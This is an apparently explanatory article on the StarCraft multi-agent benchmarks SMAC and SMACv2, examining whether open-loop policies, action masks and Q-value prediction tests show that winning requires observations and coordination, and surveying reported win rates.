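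The mask can also help when chance changes how long it takes to kill an enemy. Suppose the plan is to attack enemy 1 for eight steps and then enemy 2. If enemy 1 dies after seven steps, an agent replaying a fixed list of orders wastes the eighth on a dead target, while an agent that attacks the highest-ranked enemy the mask allows switches to enemy 2 at once. If enemy 1 survives for nine steps, the agent with the fixed list leaves it wounded but still fighting at full strength, while an agent that ranks enemy 1 first finishes it off. Variable delays between shots would probably cause small timing differences like these.

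There is some evidence that agents do rely on the mask. In a later experiment, Ellis and colleagues hid each enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. This made little difference to win rates until they removed the mask as well. They suggested that the mask encourages agents to put heavy weight on attack actions, because the environment rules out impossible attacks. They also pointed out that the two armies start close together, so finding the enemy is not very hard. Since the enemy attacks at once, even a team that stood still would soon have targets.

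But the mask probably does not explain all of the open-loop successes. The closest-enemy script gives a rough measure of how well simple focus fire works. It did well on 2s3z and 1c3s5z, where a mask and a fixed ranking might account for much of what open-loop MAPPO achieved. But it lost most battles on every other scenario, including 3s5z and bane_vs_bane, where open-loop MAPPO also matched closed-loop MAPPO. The comparison is loose, because the script chose targets by distance rather than number and had more information than the mask reveals. Still, it suggests that the timing of the agents' actions mattered too. Open-loop MAPPO's failure on every SMACv2 map also suggests this, since teams and starting positions vary there but the mask remains.

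The results therefore support the claim that teams can win several scenarios when each agent knows only the time, its identity and which actions it can take. Such an agent doesn't know the enemies' health or unit types, and all it knows about their positions is whether it can hit them. The results don't establish that agents can win by replaying a fixed list of orders, which is how Ellis and colleagues describe an open-loop policy. Establishing that would require removing the mask and letting invalid orders do nothing, as in the experiment with hidden enemies.

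It also knows almost nothing about its teammates. The one exception is the Medivac, whose options are to heal particular teammates rather than to attack. For the inference from win rate to coordination, this matters more than the information about enemies. The agents could not see a teammate retreat, take damage or die, so they could not have won by responding to any of these things, except in so far as they changed which actions were valid. (Whether agents that keep to a joint plan are coordinating anyway is a separate question.)

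### Why failure shows less than success

The restricted teams that won and those that lost do not provide equally strong evidence. For any scenario, three win rates stand in a fixed order:

*trained open-loop team* ≤ *best possible open-loop team* ≤ *best possible team*

Whether a scenario requires observations depends on the best win rate any open-loop team could achieve, which nobody can measure directly. Training an open-loop team that wins 95% of its battles proves that this rate is at least 95%. If the trained team never wins, the best rate remains unknown, because training may have missed a winning policy or there may have been none to find.

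Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, while closed-loop MAPPO succeeded. Ellis and colleagues then trained open-loop QMIX on the same scenario, and it did well, so open-loop MAPPO's failure must have been due to how MAPPO learned. Without the QMIX result, that failure would have looked like good evidence that the scenario requires observations.

Open-loop MAPPO's failure on corridor is weak evidence that the scenario can't be won without observations. Closed-loop QMIX also almost never won there until Hu and colleagues changed its training, so its early failures did not mean the scenario was unwinnable.

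Open-loop teams are also at a disadvantage during training, because agents have to experiment to learn. In these experiments, QMIX agents still chose actions at random 5% of the time late in training. Five agents that all survive for 30 steps make 150 choices, and the probability that none of them is random is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 2,200. A timetable therefore almost never runs undisturbed during training. When a Marine moves at random, closed-loop agents can see what has changed and adjust, but open-loop agents continue with the timetable. Even a deterministic battle is unpredictable for a team that keeps disturbing its own plan and cannot observe the result, so a good timetable may look bad for most of training.

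An open-loop team's failure is stronger evidence that a scenario requires observations when a closed-loop team trained in the same way succeeds. On corridor, closed-loop MAPPO did learn to win, so observations at least made a winning policy easier for MAPPO to find. On 5m_vs_6m, even this is doubtful, because the closed-loop team also did poorly. The scale of its plot is again marked only up to 40%, far below the 89% that Yu and colleagues had reported for their version of MAPPO. The open-loop team's failure there is therefore weak evidence about what the scenario requires.

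Only an upper limit on how well open-loop teams can do would prove that a scenario requires observations. In the toy battle that limit is easy to find, because there are just 16 ways to send two Marines down four roads, and none of them wins more than a quarter of the time. Nobody can check every timetable for 5m_vs_6m this way. Trying more algorithms and training them for longer would make continued failure more persuasive, but still not conclusive. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) went further by testing blind agents, which lack even the timestep, on other benchmarks. There too, a blind team's success is stronger evidence than its failure. Winning the four SMAC scenarios on which the open-loop approach failed may require observations, but the experiment does not prove it.

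## SMACv2: randomising the teams and starting positions

A fixed timetable of actions could win on many of the old maps because every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places. Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to remove that regularity by drawing each team's units and their starting positions at random for every battle. SMACv2 also gives each type of unit its sight and attack ranges from the ordinary game. The programming interface hasn't changed, so an algorithm written for SMAC only has to accept inputs of a different size.

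### The three changes

StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, and units of different races cannot fight on the same team. SMACv2 therefore has separate scenarios for each race. It uses three unit types per race and draws them with fixed probabilities.

| Race | Common types (45% each) | Rare type (10%) | Why the third type is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac | It can only heal, and battles with many of them become strange and very long |
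| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus | It is so powerful that with several of them nothing else matters |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling | It blows itself up, so agents learn to hide in corners and wait for the enemy's to explode |

SMACv2 has 15 scenarios, five for each race. Of each race's five, three are symmetric, with 5, 10 or 20 units on each side, and two are asymmetric, with 10 units against 11 and 20 against 23. In a symmetric scenario such as protoss_5_vs_5, the enemy receives the same types of unit as the learning team, so neither side can draw the better army. In an asymmetric scenario, the enemy also has one or three extra units, drawn with the same probabilities. For example, the extra enemy in protoss_10_vs_11 has a 10% chance of being a Colossus.

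SMACv2 has two kinds of starting position. In a "reflect" start, the allied units appear at random points on one side of the map and the enemy units appear at the mirror images of those points. The original SMAC also had the armies face each other, but clustered each army together. In a "surround" start, the allied units begin in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals, so the attack comes from several directions.

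The change to attack ranges matters most for melee units, which fight at close quarters. In the original SMAC, an agent could order a Zealot to attack from a distance of six, the same as for a Stalker, and the game would then move the Zealot to its target. In SMACv2, the agent has to move the Zealot most of the way itself, because it can order an attack only from within the unit's own range. Ellis and colleagues set a minimum attack range of 2 because melee units proved too hard to use with their true ranges.

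### Generating one battle

The default settings in the public code for SMACv2 generate a battle of terran_5_vs_5 as follows:

1. The scenario settles the race and the size of both teams: five Terran units a side.
2. The environment draws a unit type for each agent. Suppose agents 1 and 4 get Marines, agents 2 and 5 get Marauders, and agent 3 gets a Medivac.
3. The enemy receives the same army: two Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac.
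4. The environment chooses a reflect or a surround start with equal probability. Suppose it chooses reflect.
5. It places the allied units at random on one side of a flat map 32 units square, then mirrors them. If an allied unit starts at the point (6, 20), an enemy starts at (26, 20).
6. The battle then runs much as in SMAC, except that each agent also observes its own coordinates on the map.

In the next battle, agent 3 might be a Marine in the middle of a ring of enemies.

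Five agents with three possible unit types can be assigned units in 243 ways. These make only 21 different armies if it doesn't matter which agent gets which unit, and some armies are much more common than others. Armies of three Marines and two Marauders appear in 18% of battles, as do armies of two Marines and three Marauders. Much of the variety in terran_5_vs_5 therefore comes from the starting positions and from agents not knowing in advance which unit they will control.

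### What SMACv2 leaves unchanged

The enemy still follows the built-in AI's script, and each scenario has a fixed number of units. By default, every battle takes place on the same flat ground, so SMACv2 has nothing like the narrow passage in SMAC's corridor map.

SMACv2 uses the same probabilities in training and testing. A test battle will usually differ in detail from every training battle, but only because it is a new random draw from the same distribution. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that SMACv2 creates a shift between the training and test distributions, and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the number of units among the things the benchmark randomises. Neither description fits the design that Ellis and colleagues set out.

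A high win rate on SMACv2 would therefore show that a team can handle new armies and starting positions drawn with the same probabilities as in training, but it would show little about how the team handles unusual armies. For example, a team of five includes three or more Colossi in fewer than one battle in a hundred, so it could play those battles badly with almost no effect on its win rate.

### Baseline results

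Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX on all 15 scenarios. QPLEX is a later relative of QMIX that can represent more complicated joint values. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO. They trained every algorithm for 10 million steps, with three runs per scenario, and tested it in 20 battles after every 2,000 steps.

No algorithm came near the almost perfect scores reached on the old benchmark. Ellis and colleagues again give learning curves without final figures, and the highest mark on the vertical axis is 80%. They call the win rates on symmetric scenarios "roughly even", which seems to mean that teams won about as often as they lost. Win rates were very low on asymmetric scenarios, especially with 20 units against 23. Army size mattered much less than the imbalance between the armies, and 20 against 20 was about as hard as 5 against 5. All the algorithms did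 worse on the Zerg scenarios than on most others.

QMIX generally performed best. It finished far ahead of MAPPO on protoss_20_vs_20 and protoss_10_vs_11 and close to it elsewhere, and it usually needed less training. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so access to the full state during training again brought little benefit. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several scenarios, but the comparison is not quite fair because Ellis and colleagues tuned QMIX and MAPPO for SMACv2, using a small grid of settings for each, and ran QPLEX with the settings from its original paper.

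Small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference. For a team that wins half its battles, the average win rate over three runs of 20 test battles each has a standard error of about six percentage points from chance in those battles alone.

Open-loop training produced no good policy on any of the 15 scenarios, including those where QMIX and MAPPO both did well.

### Which changes made the battles hard

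To find out how much each change contributed, Ellis and colleagues undid the changes one at a time and retrained MAPPO on the five-unit scenarios only. They used only MAPPO because it trains faster than QMIX.

Random starting positions added the most difficulty. When Ellis and colleagues removed them, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles. It did about equally well with reflect starts alone and with surround starts alone, and mixing the two did not seem to make the task harder. The researchers find this unsurprising, because agents can tell the kind of battle from the starting positions.

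For every race, MAPPO also did much better with the easiest choice of units than with the standard mixture. Protoss and Zerg armies were easier to win with when they had only melee units than when they had only ranged units. Allied units can lure the built-in AI out of position because it tends to chase them aggressively, and melee units can exploit this more easily. Terran armies have no melee units, but those built around Marines were slightly easier to win with than those built around Marauders.

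Ellis and colleagues conclude that random unit types and random starts "combine to explain" the difficulty. When they removed the random starts, MAPPO won almost every battle, even though the teams were apparently still random. Varied armies therefore seem to cause serious difficulty only when the starting positions also vary. Two earlier variants of SMAC randomised the number or types of units without SMACv2's random starts, so they may have been easier than their variety suggested. Nobody ran the open-loop policy on the version of SMACv2 with fixed starts, so it is unclear whether that policy would fail when only the teams are random.

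Using the true sight and attack ranges made the battles only a little harder. A feed-forward policy did significantly worse than a recurrent one but still learned to play reasonably well. Ellis and colleagues infer that the main difficulty of SMACv2 is coping with many different battles rather than keeping track of hidden information. They built a separate, harder variant for hidden information. The gap was proportionally larger on the Zerg scenario. They suggest this is because exploding Banelings also hurt nearby allies, which gives a team a reason to spread out.

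### Does SMACv2 require observations?

Ellis and colleagues call the open-loop policy's failure "strong evidence" that they have fixed SMAC's lack of stochasticity. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the changes "ensure" that the benchmark requires closed-loop policies.

The obvious weakness is that the paper tests only one open-loop algorithm, a version of MAPPO. Open-loop QMIX is the natural next one to try, because it succeeded on the old map 2c_vs_64zg where open-loop MAPPO failed, and closed-loop QMIX was generally at least as strong as closed-loop MAPPO on SMACv2. The paper also describes the open-loop policy as identical to MAPPO apart from its inputs, and reports no separate search for settings that suit it.

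The open-loop teams' failure on the asymmetric scenarios is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Closed-loop teams, which can see the battle, seldom won there either, particularly with 20 units against 23, so we can't conclude that the open-loop teams lost because they couldn't see it.

The evidence is much stronger on the symmetric scenarios, because closed-loop MAPPO learned to win a fair share of its battles there under the same training. The missing observations are therefore the likely cause of the open-loop policy's failure. The open-loop agents presumably still had the action mask, since SMACv2 removes it only in the variant for hidden information. They could therefore have let the enemy come to them and attacked whatever was in range, but open-loop MAPPO did not learn to make even this strategy work well.

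SMACv2's design gives a further reason to expect timetables to fail. In protoss_5_vs_5, agent 3 controls a Stalker, which should usually keep its distance, in 45% of battles, and a Zealot, which has to close in, in another 45%. A timetable must give it the same orders in both cases. A timetable that worked only when all five agents had particular types of unit could win at most 1.8% of battles (0.45⁵). Timetables need not be so sensitive to unit types, though. Marines and Marauders both shoot from a distance, so similar orders might suit either.

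So teams very probably need observations to match the closed-loop win rates on the symmetric scenarios. But "ensure" is too strong, because justifying it would require an upper limit on the win rates of open-loop teams, and nobody has established one.

A task can require observations without requiring coordination. An agent in SMACv2 has to find out which unit it controls and where the enemy is, but it could do both while ignoring its teammates. Inferring coordination from win rate first assumes that winning requires agents to act on what they observe. The redesign makes that assumption hold, but it does not by itself show that a higher win rate means better coordination.

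### Why win rates may be low

Some of the randomly generated battles in SMACv2 might be unwinnable for any team, so even a perfect team may not win every battle. If 40% were unwinnable, the best possible win rate would be 60%, and a team that won 50% of its battles would already be close to it. A 50% win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have half of the coordination they need.

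Ellis and colleagues give no upper bound on the win rate for any scenario, and no one else seems to have published one. In their five-unit experiments with fixed starting positions, MAPPO won nearly every battle, apparently with randomly drawn teams, which suggests that the draw of units alone seldom makes a battle unwinnable. Unlucky starting positions could still make one unwinnable. MAPPO did about as well on surround starts as on reflect starts, although surround starts look more dangerous.

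Much less is known about the asymmetric scenarios. In protoss_20_vs_23, at least one of the three extra enemies is a Colossus in 27% of battles, and nobody knows how many of those battles a perfect team could win. One way to find out would be to train a specialist team on each of a sample of individual draws of teams and starting positions. Any draw that a specialist learned to win must be winnable, so the share of such draws would give a rough minimum for the highest achievable win rate.

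Short training may also have caused low win rates. On several maps, including those with 10 units against 11 and 20 against 20, MAPPO's win rate still appeared to be rising when training stopped at 10 million steps. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that MAPPO might have overtaken QMIX with more computing power.

The reward may also be partly responsible. As in SMAC, agents learn from a shaped reward that counts damage and kills as well as victory. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a new method, MRVF, with QMIX on SMACv2. MRVF earned slightly more reward but had a similar win rate. The paper argues that in such cases the reward is the better measure of an algorithm, because the algorithm was trained to maximise it. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it also suggests that poor teamwork may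 not explain every defeat, since some teams may have learned to do a lot of damage without winning.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Published scores on the standard scenarios give little sign that SMACv2 is near its ceiling, although the highest achievable win rate is unknown. *MAGIC* (2026) introduces a method based on agents' causal influence on one another and reports a strong recent result, a win rate of 66.5% on protoss_5_vs_5, averaged over five runs. The table compares MAGIC with QMIX, MAPPO and SCIC, its closest rival on that scenario, and includes two of the old SMAC maps. All figures are percentages.

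| Method | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | protoss_5_vs_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 78.5 | 48.2 | 36.8 |
| MAPPO | 90.5 | 54.8 | 47.5 |
| SCIC | 91.8 | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| MAGIC | 95.6 | 83.4 | 66.5 |

All four methods did worse on protoss_5_vs_5 than on either old map. But the baselines QMIX and MAPPO had each reached a median win rate of 100% on corridor in 2021, and both fell far short of that in this comparison, probably because they were trained for less time or tuned less. Their scores on protoss_5_vs_5, and perhaps MAGIC's, may be low for the same reason.

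The areas under the learning curves suggest the same thing. For protoss_5_vs_5, *MAGIC* reports an area of 22.3 for MAPPO and 15.4 for QMIX. If these are average win rates over training, each algorithm's average is a little under half its final win rate. A team that improved steadily from zero until the last step would average exactly half, so the figures are consistent with teams that were still improving when training ended, although a long period without progress followed by a plateau would look similar. On the old map 3s5z, MAPPO had an area of 80.2 and a final win rate of 94.1%, which suggests that it had levelled off early.

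Older methods sometimes level off on SMACv2 when better results are still possible. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method called MACA kept improving after the other methods tested had mostly stopped, and it finished significantly ahead of them all.

Researchers who record battles for later training have had the same difficulty. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) used teams trained with QMIX to record 2,000 battles for each of several Terran and Protoss scenarios, and these teams won between 40% and 44% of them. The paper labels the recordings "medium" quality, so the figures are not QMIX's best. *MASTARS* (2026), which also used QMIX, reports that its recordings did not reach near-expert performance (a win rate close to 100%) and attributes this to the randomness and difficulty of SMACv2. Without an upper bound on the win rate,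 though, it is unclear whether an expert could win that often.

The amount of training can matter more than the choice of method. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports a win rate of 0.3% on protoss_5_vs_5, where MAGIC won 66.5%. Its teams trained for only 287,000 steps, less than 3% of the 10 million that Ellis and colleagues used, and the paper presents the result as coming from a short training budget. SMACv2 scores are therefore very hard to interpret without their training budgets.

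The name SMACv2 is not always a reliable guide to what was tested. *Adaptive Context Length Optimization with Low-Frequency Truncation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports SMACv2 win rates of about 80% on the maps 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor, which are not among the benchmark's 15 scenarios. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) also uses the old map names, and explains that its versions have random starting positions and, where the scenario supports it, random armies. Such hybrids may be good tests, but their scores cannot show how close anyone is to solving protoss_5_vs_5.

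Scores from SMAX need similar care. SMAX is a fast reimplementation of SMAC-style battles that runs without StarCraft II, with its own version of the SMACv2 scenarios. Wizwand's *Multi-Agent Control on SMAX SMACv2 (smacv2_10_units)* (2026), a web page of published results, lists MAPPO at 63.5% after 10 million steps on battles with ten units, and the leading method, GPAE, at 75%. Both scores are higher than MAGIC's on protoss_5_vs_5, but they come from a different simulator. Even within StarCraft II, the SMACv2 instructions warn that results from different versions of the game are not comparable with the benchmark's published baselines.

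## How far value estimates depend on observations

The open-loop experiment gives something close to a yes or no answer on whether a team can learn to win each scenario without observations. Ellis and colleagues also ran a second test, which measures the degree to which value estimates depend on observations. They took QMIX teams trained with their usual observations, then trained new networks to predict those teams' joint Q-values (estimates of the reward the team will still collect) with some or all of the observations hidden. If hiding enemy health makes the Q-values much harder to predict, they depend on enemy health, and the rise in error indicates how strongly.

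### Copying a team's Q-values

For each scenario, the test has five steps:

1. Train three QMIX teams, each from a different random initialisation.
2. Record each team in 8,192 battles for training and 4,096 for evaluation, along with its Q-values.
3. Choose some features and set them to zero, both in the agents' observations and in the full state that QMIX's mixing network uses.
4. Train a new network with the same architecture to predict the original Q-values from what remains. Stop when its error on the evaluation battles has not fallen for 50 passes through the training data.
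5. Take the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) and divide it by the mean Q-value.

Ellis and colleagues call each choice of hidden features a mask. The "everything" mask hides all the features and the "nothing" mask hides none. A network trained under the "nothing" mask has the same inputs as the original, so it could in principle copy it exactly. In practice, imperfect training leaves an error that varies between scenarios. It is 14% of the mean Q-value on 5m_vs_6m and 1.8% on 2c_vs_64zg.

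Dependence on observations is therefore measured by how much the error rises when they are hidden. Hiding the observations raised the error by similar amounts, 7.3 percentage points on 5m_vs_6m and 5.4 on 2c_vs_64zg. Comparing only the errors with everything hidden, 21% and 7.2%, would make the first scenario look three times as dependent on observations.

### What the "everything" mask leaves in

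Because the agents' networks are recurrent, they can still count timesteps when the mask sets every input to zero. Ellis and colleagues rely on this when they take a low error to mean that the timestep alone is enough to infer the Q-values.

If the timestep is the only input left, the best prediction for step 20 is the average Q-value at step 20 across all the recorded battles, and the error is the standard deviation around that average. The test then measures how much a team's prospects differ between battles at the same timestep.

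Other information may remain after masking too. Ellis and colleagues list the hidden features as health, shield, position and distance for both sides, plus the last actions of allies. They do not list unit types, an agent's identity or its own last action. The mask for allied health leaves each agent's own health visible, and the published description is unclear about whether the "everything" mask removes it.

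The recorded actions may also leak information. QMIX normally computes the Q-value of a joint action from each agent's score for the action it took. If the new networks do the same, the actions give them information about the battle, much as the action mask does. Any such leak would lower the error under the "everything" mask and make the Q-values look less dependent on observations than they are.

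### Results on both benchmarks

Ellis and colleagues tested nine SMAC scenarios and the three symmetric SMACv2 scenarios with five units a side. The errors in the table are percentages of the mean Q-value, averaged over three teams. The last column is in percentage points.

| Scenario | Mean Q-value | Error, everything hidden | Error, nothing hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 8.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
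| 27m_vs_30m | 9.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 12.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| MMM2 | 9.4 | 8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| corridor | 7.0 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 7.0 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.7 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 7.5 | 12 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 8.1 | 21 | 14 | 7.3 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 8.4 | 17.9 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| terran_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 8.2 | 24.3 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
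| zerg_5_vs_5 (SMACv2) | 7.2 | 33 | 15.7 | 17.6 |

In the main text, Ellis and colleagues say that the error on SMAC with everything hidden is 5 to 10% for most of an episode and peaks at about 15%. That fits most scenarios but not 5m_vs_6m, where even the average error is 21%. The largest difference on SMAC is 7.3 points and the smallest on SMACv2 is 11.9, and they conclude that SMACv2 is significantly more stochastic.

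The size of this gap depends on how one removes the training error. If the error from imperfect training is unrelated to the error from missing information, the squares of the two root-mean-square errors add up, so it makes more sense to subtract the squares and take the root than to subtract the errors directly. This gives about 16% for 5m_vs_6m in SMAC and 17% for protoss_5_vs_5 in SMACv2, too close to separate with three teams each. The other two SMACv2 scenarios come out at 22% and 29%, and no other SMAC scenario is above about 10%. The general pattern holds, but the two benchmarks are no longer clearly separated.

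The results agree only roughly with the open-loop experiment, which covered eight of the nine SMAC scenarios. The four scenarios on which open-loop policies failed mostly show larger differences than the four on which they did well, but 2c_vs_64zg is an exception. Its Q-values depend more on observations than those of 3s5z_vs_3s6z, yet open-loop QMIX did well on 2c_vs_64zg and found no good policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

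### Which features mattered

Enemy health was the most informative single feature on all three SMACv2 scenarios and on six of the nine SMAC scenarios. Hiding only this feature raised the error by 2.2 or 2.3 points on each SMACv2 scenario. On 2c_vs_64zg, it accounted for 3.7 points of the total difference of 5.4. On corridor, the enemies' positions mattered slightly more.

The reward partly explains this. Teams earn points for the damage they deal, so the enemies' remaining health roughly measures how many points are still available. That health would help predict the Q-values even of a team that ignored it when choosing targets.

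Hiding all information about allies raised the error by 4 to 5 points on SMACv2, compared with 5.5 to 7.4 points for enemies. On 2c_vs_64zg, where each Colossus has one teammate, hiding everything about that teammate added only 0.2 points. The SMACv2 figures show that the value estimates depend on the state of the team, but not that agents adjust their actions to one another. This dependence is expected, since a team with several badly wounded members has worse prospects.

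Masking one feature at a time can also understate its importance, because other features may reveal the same information. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, hiding everything about allies except their last actions added 0.8 points, and hiding the actions as well brought the total to 3.5. In their 2022 preprint, Ellis and colleagues report that hiding only the last actions also made little difference on this map. They explain that an agent can often infer what a teammate just did from the teammate's situation, so either kind of information can replace the other.

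### Why a predictable value can hide a need for observations

The future reward of a team that nearly always wins is predictable, even if the team needs its observations to win. The toy battle at the crossroads is an extreme case. With four equally likely roads, Marines that can see the enemy always win. If a win earns one point and rewards are not discounted, the value of their first joint action is therefore 1 in every battle. A network that received only the timestep would predict that value without error, although the best open-loop team wins only 25% of its battles.

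The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose a Marine can attack either of two enemies at step 20. Exactly one of them is wounded, and each is equally likely to be the wounded one. Everything else about the team's play stays the same.

| Situation | Value of attacking enemy 1 | Value of attacking enemy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 1 is wounded | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Enemy 2 is wounded | 9.3 | 9.5 |

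Suppose a Marine can attack either of two enemies, and each is the wounded one in half the battles. Attacking the wounded enemy is worth 10.5 when it is the first and 9.5 when it is the second, and attacking the other enemy is worth 0.2 less. A Marine that can see which enemy is wounded attacks that one, so the value of its choice averages 10. A network given only the timestep predicts 10 every time and is off by 0.5. That 5% error would be low even for SMAC, but the timestep gives no reason to prefer either attack, because each is worth 9.9 on average.

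Small gaps between the Q-values of different actions are plausible in these battles, because a Q-value assumes that the team plays as usual after the action. A Marine that shoots the wrong enemy once can correct the mistake a step later, but a team without observations can't, so its losses accumulate. If it chose wrongly in half of 50 decisions, and the gap stayed at 0.2, it would lose 50 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 points, or half the value of the battle.

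Ellis and colleagues argue that if the timestep were enough to infer the joint Q-value, the task would not be decentralised, because every agent knows the time and could follow the same central policy. This holds if the timestep determines the values of all the joint actions precisely enough to rank them. In the example, guaranteeing the right choice would require predicting each action's value to within 0.1, which is half the gap and 1% of the mean. Ellis and colleagues report errors several times larger than that and do not report the gaps between actions, so their results can't show that the timestep was enough to choose well.

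The 2022 preprint contains a hint that the problem is real. Ellis and colleagues observed that Q-values remained predictable even on scenarios where the open-loop policy failed completely, and took this as a sign that the learned policies need not generalise well. Small action gaps could also explain it. On corridor, the error with everything hidden was only 7.8%, but open-loop MAPPO learned nothing while closed-loop MAPPO learned to win. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the open-loop failure may also have been a failure of training.

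The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose attacking enemy 1 is worth 13 and attacking enemy 2 is worth 12 in half the battles, but 7 and 6 in the other half, perhaps because the team drew a weaker army. Predicting the value of the better action from the timestep alone gives an error of 3, or 30% of the mean. But attacking enemy 1 is always the better action, so choosing it requires no observation. Some of the high error on SMACv2 could come from such differences between battles.

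### Comparing teams that win with teams that often lose

Differences in how well the trained teams play also weaken the comparison between SMAC and SMACv2. Ellis and colleagues describe the QMIX teams as near-perfect on SMAC, but QMIX won only about half its battles on the symmetric SMACv2 scenarios. That difference alone could make Q-values harder to predict on SMACv2.

Suppose that late in a battle the outcome is already clear, and that a win is worth 8 points and a defeat nothing. For a team that wins 98% of its battles, the standard deviation of the value across battles is 8 × √(0.98 × 0.02), or about 1.1. For a team that wins half, it is 4. A network that receives only the timestep would therefore make errors more than three times as large for the weaker team, even if both teams played the same scenario.

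The SMAC results fit this explanation to some extent. Hiding the observations made the most difference on 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z. With the same settings, Hu and colleagues' QMIX teams still lost some battles on those two scenarios, but typically won every battle on most of the others. Values may have been harder to predict on those two scenarios because the teams sometimes lost. But the teams may instead have lost because the battles were less predictable, and the published errors can't separate these explanations.

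Repeating the regression with weaker SMAC teams that win only half their battles would show how much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from win rate. It would not solve the problem of small differences in value between actions. To address that, one could take the actions to which the network without observations assigns the highest values, and measure how far their original Q-values fall below those of the best actions. Information-theoretic methods instead directly measure how much agents' actions depend on what they observe.

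## When hidden information matters to a teammate

An agent can rely heavily on its own observations without ever needing to know what a teammate has seen. Ellis and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary partial observability, where each agent sees less than the full state, from meaningful partial observability, which has four conditions:

- One agent observes a piece of information.
- The information bears on what a teammate should do, now or later.
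- The teammate does not already know it.
- The teammate cannot infer it from its own observations.

They argue that without this property, a task is not truly decentralised, because each agent can either ignore what it cannot see or work it out alone.

### Trying the conditions at the crossroads

In the toy battle, two Marines each choose one of four roads and then fire, and they win only if both chose the enemy's road. The table compares cases that differ in what each Marine can see. Its last two columns give the best possible win rate when the Marines cannot communicate and when they can communicate freely before moving.

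| Version of the battle | Condition that fails | No messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy's road is random and neither Marine sees the enemy | Nobody observes the information | 25% | 25% |
| The enemy is always to the north and only Marine 1 sees the colour of its armour | The colour does not affect what Marine 2 should do | 100% | 100% |
| The enemy's road is random and both Marines see the enemy | Marine 2 already knows the road | 100% | 100% |
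| The Marines arrive by a random road, the enemy is always on the opposite one, and only Marine 1 sees it | Marine 2 can infer the road | 100% | 100% |
| The enemy's road is random and only Marine 1 sees the enemy | None | 25% | 100% |

Messages help only when all four conditions hold. When they do, Marine 1 always finds the right road, but Marine 2 has to guess and is right one time in four. This suggests that we can test for meaningful partial observability in general by checking whether the best possible win rate would rise if agents could freely share what they observe.

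Agents can also share information without a message channel. If the battle lasted one step longer, Marine 1 could set off at once, and Marine 2 could wait to see which way it went and then follow. This is implicit communication, in which teammates learn something from an agent's ordinary actions. Marine 2 can infer the enemy's road from Marine 1's move, so the inference condition has to mean that an agent cannot work out the information without a teammate's help.

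Some benchmarks are designed so that one agent needs information only its teammate can see. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Speaker-Listener task, in which a stationary speaker sees the goal and has to guide a listener there. The listener learns about the goal only through the speaker's messages.

### Why randomness is not enough

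Partial observability is meaningful only if the environment is random, because without randomness the agents can follow a fixed timetable of actions. But randomness is not sufficient. In the crossroads example, the enemy's road is random whether one Marine or both can see the enemy, but messages are useless when both can see it.

SMAC's sight ranges make most battles resemble the case where both Marines see the enemy. An agent sees everything within nine units and can attack within six, so it can see every enemy it could attack. An enemy that only a teammate can see is more than nine units from the agent, so the agent would have to move more than three units closer before it could fire. The teammate's information might therefore affect where the agent should go, but not which enemy it should shoot now.

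Even that advantage is usually small, because the two armies start close together. Allied agents that stay near each other also see mostly the same things. If two agents stand three units apart, each sees about 79% of the area the other sees.

SMACv2 randomises the armies and their positions, but its units still see further than they can shoot. Some of the randomised details are also easy to infer. In a symmetric scenario with a reflect start, the enemy army mirrors the allied one, so an agent that sees its whole team at the start could work out the enemy's units and positions without seeing any of them.

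*AgentMixer* (2024) tested whether information beyond an agent's own view helps in SMACv2. Ordinary MAPPO agents did about as well as agents that received the full state while playing. The full state contains everything a teammate could report, so this suggests that these agents had little to gain from communication. The result is not conclusive, since the agents may not have learned to use the extra input well. Tessera and colleagues' 2026 measurements also give no sign that the redesign made private information matter in more scenarios.

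An explicit message channel has not produced a clear benefit either. In *SMAC-Talk*, Sol and Najjaran (2026) had language models control the units in SMACv2-style battles and let each unit message teammates that could see it. They tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 in teams of five and ten, with 100 battles per combination. Averaged over these combinations, messages raised the win rate of agents that chose actions without reasoning from 15.5% to 19.5%. But they lowered the win rate of agents that reasoned freely first from 28.5% to 22%.

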